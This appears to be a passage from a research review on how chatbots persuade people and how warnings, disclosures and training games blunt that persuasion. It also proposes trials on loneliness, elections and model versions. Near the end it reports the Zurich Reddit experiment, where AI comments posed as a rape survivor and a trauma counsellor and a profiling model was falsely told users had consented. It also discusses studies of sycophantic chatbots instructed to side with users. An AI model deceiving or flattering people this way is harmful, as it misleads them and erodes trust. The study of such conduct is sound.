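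The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The result might not apply to AI-written posts on social media, where readers often don't know who or what wrote them.

Among people who learned the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points, which was 6.8 points less than among people who saw only the AI label (interval 4.4 to 9.3). They reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

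Some of the reduction may reflect people's reluctance to report that their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is about to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did. Researchers can't distinguish this reluctance from real resistance using ratings on a scale.

The disclosure also depends on the campaign being honest about its instructions, and a dishonest campaign has the most reason to lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be compulsory and open to audit. They also acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to them. Even an honest disclosure may not be enough when people have little at stake. For example, more than half of the book buyers chose sponsored titles despite a warning and labels.

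### A warning about chatbots in general

A general warning can work without the campaign's cooperation because it doesn't have to reveal any particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on such a warning with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

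Participants then talked with a model that usually argued against their existing opinion. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some participants also read which side it would take. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (interval: 36.8% to 59.5%).

In points, the reduction was 2.06 on the 0 to 100 scale, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, so this is a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half. The two calculations weight the topics differently and needn't agree, but the gap makes "about half" less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

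Both figures may also understate the warning's effect. The model usually argued against each person's starting view, so some of the 8.42 points probably came from people drifting back towards their normal answer. A warning about AI would not prevent that drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

The housing experiment supports the warning more clearly than the other experiment does. With Grok, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, but the interval just included zero. Telling people which side the model would take reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not significantly more than the general warning did. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

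### A warning about flattery

The political warnings prepared people for a chatbot that would usually disagree with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a banner could protect people from a sycophantic chatbot, which takes the user's side.

Each of 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw no banner, and others saw one stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A more explicit banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The most severe version also mentioned harm to people's relationships and wellbeing.

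The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two more explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again (d = 0.11 to 0.18). But neither made people significantly less sure they had been in the right or significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. The preregistration set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The intervals for the two explicit banners' effects on how far people thought they were in the right included reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so either banner could still have had an effect that mattered. The clearest evidence that a banner failed is for the most severe version's effect on people's willingness to make amends, where the interval excluded improvements larger than 0.09.

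The drop in people's intention to return could also matter, because a banner that makes people open a sycophantic chatbot less often could reduce the chatbot's influence over months, even if each conversation has the same effect. However, the experiment measured only what people expected to do.

### Playing the part of a language model

Some researchers think people need practice, not just warnings. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people should experience how AI fails as well as learn facts about it. The paper bases this on an analogy with William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory, which compares persuasion to a disease. According to the theory, people who meet a weakened version of an argument may develop defences against the full version.

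In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested something similar, a 15-minute game called LLMimic in which players take the role of a language model. They predict words, imitate sample answers and then pick the reply a reward model would prefer, while a score shows how well their training is going. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals.

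The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot's request or recommendation than those who had watched the video.

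The 42% drop is in the odds of going along with the chatbot, so the drop in the number of people who did so is smaller. If 50 in every 100 people in the control group had gone along with it, 42% lower odds would mean about 37 in every 100 among players. The interval is wide, from 65% lower odds to only 4% lower. Participants knew they wouldn't lose any real money, which makes it easier to agree to a large payment.

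The players scored higher on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, but this improvement didn't explain why they resisted more. They may have learned to recognise persuasion from the game's examples without learning anything useful about how models work. A version of the game without those examples would help to test this explanation.

Short lessons have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) report that one lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

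### Who finds AI appealing

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI typically want to use it more. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, especially when it did things that seem to require human qualities. A higher opinion of AI's abilities or ethics did not explain their greater receptivity.

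The video that explained next-word prediction left people feeling more positive about language models, so an explanation can make AI less mysterious and still leave it appealing. Dismissive descriptions may therefore not protect people by making AI seem less magical, although Longoni and her co-authors warn companies that demystifying AI may make it less appealing.

Receptivity is also different from susceptibility to persuasion. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* defines receptivity as interest in having AI complete tasks. An engineer might use a chatbot all day and be hard to persuade, while someone who avoids chatbots might readily believe one that contacts her about an election.

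### Why warnings about persuasion may work better

The table compares what people learned before or during their conversations and how this affected the chatbot's influence.

| Study | What people learned | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | No effect larger than 3.7 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It has instructions to change your opinion | 6.8 points less than with the AI label alone |
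| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | 2.1 points less |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot is an AI | No significant effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree with you when you are wrong | No significant effect |
| Fan and colleagues | How developers train models, with examples of persuasion | 42% lower odds of going along with it |

The contrast between the general persuasion warning and the sycophancy warnings is partly a matter of statistical precision. If opinions in Orchinik and Rand's experiments varied about as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, with a standard deviation of 27 points, the reduction of 2.06 points would be

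2.06 / 27 ≈ 0.08

in units of Cohen's d. The sycophancy banners reduced people's certainty of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These estimates are almost the same, but Orchinik and Rand had more people per group and measured opinions before the conversation as well as after it, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

The sycophancy warnings may still have removed a smaller share of the influence they targeted. In the experiment by Cheng's team, a sycophantic chatbot strengthened people's belief that they were in the right by 1.0 point on a 7-point scale. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, a reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points, or roughly a seventh of that effect.

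One explanation is that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. A person who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a flat tax can look for flaws in its case. If the chatbot agrees with her, she has no opposing case to examine and would have to argue against her own view to resist its influence.

The experiments with biased writing assistants fit this explanation, because people were writing their own posts and warnings also failed to remove the effect. A 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim's team, fits it too, because warnings about sycophancy failed to reduce overconfidence in political discussions. That result also makes it less likely that the other sycophancy warnings failed only because people were discussing personal conflicts rather than politics.

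The study of sycophancy banners offers other explanations. People may accept that flattery works on others but not on themselves. This may be true, but people tend to think the same about persuasion, and warnings still reduced persuasion. A warning might also make people feel that they understand the chatbot and so rely on it more, but that doesn't fit well with the drop in trust. The suggestion that sycophancy works through feelings is more promising, because the banners left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before.

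A warning might also need to describe the particular chatbot the user is talking to. Revealing the chatbot's actual instructions produced the largest reduction in points. But Orchinik and Rand found no significant benefit from naming the side the model would take, although their experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Practice doesn't seem essential either, since people in their experiments only read a short text.

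Differences in presentation make all these comparisons less certain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their card for at least ten seconds before the chat, while Ibrahim's team used only a banner above the chat. A card isn't enough to make a message effective, since the AI label appeared on one and made no difference, but it might help users take in a more informative message.

### Whether warnings block accurate information

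A warning that halves a chatbot's influence could make people reject good information as well as bad. In the earlier British project, about 81 in every 100 claims were more accurate than not. If people normally accepted 60% of claims and a warning reduced this to 30% regardless of accuracy, then of every 100 claims they would reject about 6 more inaccurate ones and 24 more accurate ones.

That trade-off may be acceptable, since it is reasonable to give less weight to evidence that was chosen to win an argument. But the same caution could stop a patient from accepting sound reasons to have a flu jab.

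LLMimic seems to have caused this problem to some extent, since its players were less likely to go along with the charity and hotel chatbots as well as the one asking for money without a reason. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may reduce beneficial persuasion. Among people who agreed to pay, they report that players gave more than the control group to the charity and less to the chatbot without a reason. That comparison leaves out everyone who refused, so the remaining players and controls may have been different kinds of people.

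Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. This is reassuring about people's general attitude to AI, but it doesn't show that they could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The experiments also didn't test persuasion for good causes. In the earlier experiment on perceived political bias, people who saw a model as biased were harder to persuade even when it was correcting a misconception.

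Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigns. People who learned the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health department that openly uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore lose goodwill that a campaign hiding its instructions would keep.

### What follows for dismissive descriptions

"Autocomplete" describes how a model produces text but leaves out what someone has instructed it to do. In these experiments, learning about a chatbot's possible motives reduced its influence, while learning how it predicts words made people only slightly more careful, and only with self-contradictory answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) loosely fits this pattern. Its title reports that people relied less on an AI when researchers presented it as having values, and the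 earlier research it reviews found that explaining an AI's decisions did not by itself prevent overreliance.

The machine video therefore gives little support to the claim that describing chatbots as text predictors makes people less careful. But it didn't test dismissive descriptions such as "it's just autocomplete", because it explained prediction respectfully and ended by telling viewers that language models are transforming society. The follow-up tested factual questions, and people might respond differently to a chatbot that sympathises with them about a divorce. The effect of calling answers "slop" is a separate question, because the word is a judgment about quality and might make people doubt an answer without suspecting a motive behind it.

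These experiments all measured how susceptible individuals are. Preparation also includes training, workplace agreements and laws, and a person's susceptibility doesn't determine whether she supports any of them. A voter who has learned to distrust political chatbots might demand rules to protect everyone else, or might feel safe and see no need for rules.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest to measuring preparation. In their experiment, people who learned the chatbot's aim were 0.35 points more supportive of penalties on a 7-point scale than people who saw only the AI label. But they were reacting to a campaign that had just tried to persuade them, which is different from supporting rules in advance. None of the other papers reports whether descriptions or warnings changed people's support for laws, their interest in training or other ways they might prepare.

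## Studies that could settle the open questions

Most experiments on chatbots have lasted one conversation and ended with a questionnaire. They leave open what months of use do to people, whether a developer's choices cause harm outside the chat, whether anyone votes differently, and whether dismissive descriptions change how people prepare. Researchers could study all four questions with existing methods, though some trials would have to be very large.

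### A first subscription or a paid break

The month-long trials by MIT and Oxford didn't randomly assign anyone to go the month without a chatbot, so they couldn't show whether using one makes people lonelier. One way to create such a group is to recruit people who don't use a chatbot and give one to only some of them, chosen at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no overall effect on social health or relationships.

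A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. At the 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. With about 90 people in each group, the Replika trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.4 or more. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group.

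The choice of comparison group also matters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes a six-week study in which students who had a wellness chatbot did better than students who didn't. In another study, daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned student did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

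The other approach is to pay existing users to stop. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups therefore had a similar experience at the start, which made their dropout rates less likely to differ.

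*The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that six weeks off Facebook improved emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by only 0.041. By the formula above, a study would need about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a similar trial with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. Between May and July 2026, they asked one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

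Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group saw others in person more often. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising. The gap between the groups did widen from day to day, but the average increase over the two weeks was not significant (p = 0.077).

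This is the best direct evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can make people lonelier, but it is fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, three times the effect they found. Only 74% of the control group finished, compared with 86% of the long-break group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Adjusting for dropout gave similar results, but it can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

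People in a trial like this also know what the researchers hope to see. Two weeks afterwards, the long-break group reported using AI less than the control group. Yet among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, use did not differ significantly. Their answers about loneliness could have a similar bias.

A more decisive trial would last six months and test the effects of both stopping and starting chatbot use. Researchers could pay regular users to stop for either three months or one week, and give non-users either a chatbot subscription or a music subscription of equal value. With 2,000 people in each of the four groups, the trial could lose a fifth of them and still detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Participants would report their loneliness every month, and each would choose a friend or relative to report how often the two saw each other.

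If chatbots displace human company, loneliness should fall among people who stop using them and rise among those who start, and their friends' reports should show the same changes. The opposite pattern would support the view that chatbots provide company. If the intervals excluded effects larger than 0.1 in either direction, typical users would have little to worry about.

The main weakness of the trial is that people who depend on a chatbot are unlikely to give it up for $40 a week, the rate Zhao's team offered, so researchers would learn least about the people most at risk. They could offer different amounts and check whether the effect is larger among people who require more money to take part. Even then, they would be studying what happens when one person takes a break from chatbots while her friends keep using them. People might socialise differently if a whole town stopped.

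### Randomly assigned versions of a model

To find out which chatbot people should have, researchers can randomly assign them to different ones. Chen and colleagues did this in the first experiment of their 2026 paper, using models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but only for one political conversation. Developers can run much longer comparisons because they already test new versions on some of their users before release, as OpenAI did with its flattering update.

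In a fuller trial, a developer would invite users to join a year-long study without telling them which version of the model they would get. One third would keep the standard model, and one third would get a model trained to flatter less. The rest would get a model that was less warm but agreed with users as often as the standard one, to separate the effect of warmth from that of agreement. Nobody would get a version the developer expected to be worse than the one it already sold.

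A university, rather than the company, would then survey the participants outside the chat every two months. It would ask about loneliness, any quarrels and whether they had reconciled, and decisions they regretted. Partners or friends could answer some of the same questions, since a person whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may not think anything is wrong.

If people with the less flattering version mended more quarrels and regretted fewer decisions, that would be strong evidence that flattery harms people in ordinary life and that developers can reduce the harm. If the three groups' outcomes differed by less than a margin set in advance, that would support the view that a chatbot's manner matters less than what else is going on in a user's life.

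The most serious threat to the study is that users can turn to other chatbots. Someone who finds their new version cold may open a rival company's chatbot, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers would have to keep surveying everyone who does this, count them in their original groups and ask which other chatbots they use. The developer would also have to leave the three versions unchanged for a year or update them all in the same way, which would be hard because companies replace models every few months.

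Only a trial on this scale could detect rare harms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people a year normally enter hospital with a first episode of psychosis, and a chatbot doubles this to 2 in 10,000. The number of people needed in each group is

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0001)² ≈ 235,000.

Even then, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. No university could interview 470,000 people, so the researchers would need participants' consent to search health records or platform data for signs of a crisis. Health records are better because a classifier that reads chats may count cases differently when the model's replies change.

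About 0.5% of the people Meta invited to the Facebook trial agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. At that rate, a developer would have to invite 94 million people. A company with 800 million weekly users could do that, and more people might agree to try a different version than to give up an account. But linking so many people to health records would probably require several countries' health systems.

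### A trial in a real election

Several teams have already tested chatbots on voters around an election. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned Californians to look up the November 2024 ballot measures with a chatbot called BallotBot or an ordinary digital voter guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they said they had voted. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas in which an AI voter guide made people more likely to say they intended to vote.

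These chatbots were meant to inform voters rather than persuade them. Both findings on turnout rely on self-reports. Researchers can measure turnout better with official records, which in the United States show who voted but not for whom. Allcott's team used such records in a study of Facebook and found that time away from it had almost no effect on turnout.

For a campaign chatbot, the difficulty is that so few people reply. In the campaign that Tadepalli described, 1.7% of the people who received a text answered it. Suppose that talking with the chatbot raises turnout by 2 percentage points, from a starting level of 60%. Averaged over everyone who got a text, the gain is only

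0.017 × 2 = 0.034 points,

and detecting it would take more than 30 million people in each group.

The solution is to randomise people after they reply. Everyone would get the same text, asking whether they had a few minutes to talk about their area. Half of those who replied would then talk with the campaign's chatbot and half with one that discussed recycling. The two groups would be alike because people decide to reply before they are randomly assigned. About 9,400 conversations in each group would be enough, which at a 1.7% reply rate means sending about 1.1 million texts.

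The trial could begin six weeks before polling day and run until officials publish the turnout records. The researchers would also record how many people replied and how long they stayed, and ask them about their vote before and after the election. Keeping in touch with voters for that long seems feasible, since Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 election and reached 4,385 of them (81%) again the week after.

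If 5% of the people who talked with the chatbot changed their vote, and only 1.7% of those texted replied, the change among everyone texted would be less than 0.1 percentage points. That would support the view that exposure is too low for chatbots to matter. But Stanford Impact Labs reports that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. If the same effect applied to all of them, the change would be 0.5 to 0.75 points, which could decide a close state.

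Researchers can't learn from a campaign's text what happens when people consult a chatbot they already trust. To study that, they could extend the BallotBot trial with a chatbot that openly favours one side, though its openness could make it less persuasive. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that people may regard an AI as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study, and that scepticism elsewhere could weaken its effect.

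The main threat to the trial is that the people who reply may be mostly the campaign's own supporters, who have little room to change their vote. The trial could also change the election result, because a gain of 2 points among 9,400 people is about 190 extra votes, enough to decide a council seat. Researchers should therefore choose a large state and run equal numbers of conversations for each side. Allcott's team checked that its samples were far too small to change any result.

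### Testing "autocomplete" and "capable persuader"

The experiments on labels and warnings measured how people responded to a chatbot, but provided little evidence about how people prepare for AI. To test whether dismissive descriptions of AI leave people less prepared for it, researchers would have to record which descriptions people hear and then track what they do to prepare.

Researchers could first ask people for their opinions on several policies. One group would then watch a short video describing chatbots as "just autocomplete", a second would watch one describing them as capable persuaders, and a third would watch something unrelated. Since people hear such phrases repeatedly in ordinary life, the researchers would send reminders in the same words over the next two weeks.

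Participants would next make forecasts that the researchers could score, such as how far a chatbot had moved opinion in an experiment they hadn't heard of, or how many graduate jobs employers would advertise next year. A small prize for accuracy would discourage people from answering just to express a feeling about AI.

After that, everyone would get the same chances to prepare. They could book a place on a free course, send a union representative a draft clause on AI at work, or write to a legislator about political chatbots. Only completed acts would count, since saying you support a law takes little effort. If 10% of people normally did at least one of these things, the study would need about 1,350 people per group to detect a fall to 7%.

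Six weeks later, half of each group would talk with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions, and half with one that discussed an unrelated subject. The difference in opinion change between the two halves would show how susceptible the group is to the chatbot's arguments.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how persuasive the chatbot is. Take only the people who heard "autocomplete" and those who heard no description, which makes four groups. Suppose that the chatbot normally moves opinion by 12 points, the description halves this to 6, and the standard deviation is 20. The trial has to detect the 6-point difference between those two effects, and each of the four group averages adds some error. The number per group is

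4 × 7.85 × 20² / 6² ≈ 350.

If the chatbot moves opinion by only 3 points, halving that effect leaves a difference of 1.5 points, and the number of people needed per group rises to about 5,600. Both the larger effect and the 3-point effect are plausible, because effects in the *Nature* election experiments varied widely between countries. Adding the "capable persuader" description makes six groups, so the whole trial needs about 2,100 people for the larger effect and 33,600 for the 3-point effect. Counting preparatory acts requires about 4,050 people in either case.

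These sample sizes count only people who finish the trial. Orchinik and Rand recruited 3,916 people for their warning experiments and had 3,208 left after checks and dropout, even though each person took part only once. A trial with a six-week gap would probably lose a larger share.

Studies should measure both susceptibility and preparation, because a description of chatbots could improve one and worsen the other. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 hear that chatbots are just autocomplete, and this lowers a chatbot's effect on them from 12 points to 9. The average effect across the town falls to 11.1, so a study of individuals would find the description protective. Suppose also that a proposed law, with an even chance of passing, would halve the effect on everyone by making campaigns reveal their chatbots' instructions. If the description made people care less and so cut the law's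 chance of passing by more than about 12 percentage points, the expected effect on the town would be larger than if no one had heard the description.

Rosenberg and Kagan-Kans would be right if hearing "autocomplete" lowered people's forecasts and led them to take fewer steps to prepare, without making them harder to sway. Bender's side would have the better case if people who heard it prepared just as much and resisted the chatbot better. If they resisted better but prepared less, each side would be partly right, and the remaining question would be how to weigh the added resistance against the lost preparation.

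The main risk is that the acts the trial offers participants may not be the ones that matter. A critic of AI might ignore the course and join a campaign against a data centre, and the trial would wrongly record that person as having done nothing. Each side in the dispute should therefore help choose the acts before the trial starts. The trial would also provide little evidence about magazine writers and union leaders, whose views could affect many other people's preparation.

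### Consent and deception

All of these trials would be easier to run without participants' knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, according to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For some of these posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Comments from some accounts were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to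 Black Lives Matter.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling.

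Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first argument is somewhat persuasive, because experiments with paid volunteers can't show how people respond to an AI when they don't suspect it is one. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that research without consent can sometimes be considered when no other method would answer the question, but that this study could have humiliated people or triggered distress.

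The study's flaws weaken the defence. Posters marked 9% to 18% of the AI comments as having changed their view, compared with about 3% for human replies. But the researchers randomised only which kind of AI comment a post received, not whether it received one, so the comparison with humans is not an experimental result. They also dropped more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted.

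The AI's invented identities make the result even harder to interpret, because a human who lied as freely might also have done well. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the released comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to its own experience in 65%.

Other researchers have concealed information from participants while still letting them choose whether to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants consented to a conversation but didn't learn whether their partner was human. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people consented before talking to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed at the end. When Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, they warned participants in the consent form that information might be inaccurate,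 and they took everyone who heard the false claims through a correction before they left.

Researchers can study some questions without deceiving participants. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot and others with a person, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money.

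The Zurich team could have asked the forum for volunteers willing to receive some AI-written replies over the next three months, then told them afterwards which replies those were. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Volunteers would be more suspicious than usual, so the AI might appear less persuasive than it is, but that is a smaller problem than having no randomised control group. Running the study on a private copy of the forum would also protect people who read the threads without having agreed to take part.

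Studies that take a chatbot away from participants raise a different consent problem. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because she has nobody else could be worse off during a three-month break. The consent form should state this risk. Participants should be able to return to their chatbot at any time without losing all of their payment, and a committee independent of the researchers should be able to stop the trial.

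### Access to company data

A trial of model versions requires the cooperation of the developer, which has an interest in the result. The Facebook study offers one way to limit the developer's influence. Meta's researchers were part of the team, but Meta could not block any result. The academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, took no money from the company, and registered their plan before the data were available.

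These terms do more to stop a company from suppressing results than to give researchers independent access. Meta still sent the invitations, switched off the accounts and supplied the platform data. For a chatbot trial, an outside body could hold the list showing which user got which version, and draw random samples of conversations from consenting users to check the company's classifiers. It would also need to see every change to the models and their hidden instructions. Otherwise, a company could make the standard version less flattering halfway through the trial, which could make flattery look harmless in the comparison.

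Researchers can do some of this without a company's permission. Zhao's team got its data from a browser extension and from participants who chose to share their ChatGPT records. From such data, researchers can tell when and how much people used ChatGPT, but not which hidden instructions the company had added or how it had trained the model. The extension could capture new ChatGPT messages from any device, but it would have missed conversations with other chatbots on a phone. A developer could help to close that gap only for its own product.
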